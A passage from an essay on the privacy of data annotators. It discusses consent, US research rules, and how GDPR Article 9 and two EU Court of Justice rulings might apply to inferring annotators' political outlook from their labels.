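Annotators who agree to label comments for a toxicity filter may not have agreed to let strangers study their outlook. At a minimum, developers could tell annotators that their labels will be published under a code and that others may use them to group annotators by outlook. Developers could also let people choose to have their labels published only in group totals, though the dataset might then lose the individual records of those with the most unusual views.

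Consent protects people less when they need the money. One worker in Xia and colleagues' survey uploaded a photo of his health insurance card for a task that paid $25, although he felt that it revealed very sensitive information.

US rules for research on people, which most universities follow, do not clearly cover all fingerprinting. They apply to researchers who get information about a person by interacting with them, or who use private information that identifies the person. Shmueli and colleagues argue that Mechanical Turk codes count as identifying information. They also quote an earlier view that labelling data to train a model is not research on the annotators, while studying how people label may be. Fingerprinting does study how people label. But a researcher who downloads a dataset with random annotator codes neither interacts with the annotators nor receives their identities, so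 the rules may not apply. The dataset's developers did interact with the annotators, but may never have planned to study them. The rules also exclude most research in companies.

European law focuses more on what data reveal. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing personal data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some people in public roles to declare their interests online (case C-184/20). The court held that the declarations were sensitive data because they could include a partner's name, from which readers could infer sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

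By this reasoning, a note that annotator A17 is probably conservative would be sensitive data if someone could identify A17, even if the guess were wrong. Neither case was about annotators, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a fingerprint that nobody has yet used to guess anyone's politics. The GDPR also covers only data about people who can be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. As AI agents make re-identification easier, a dataset that was anonymous when its developers published it could become personal data without any change to its contents.
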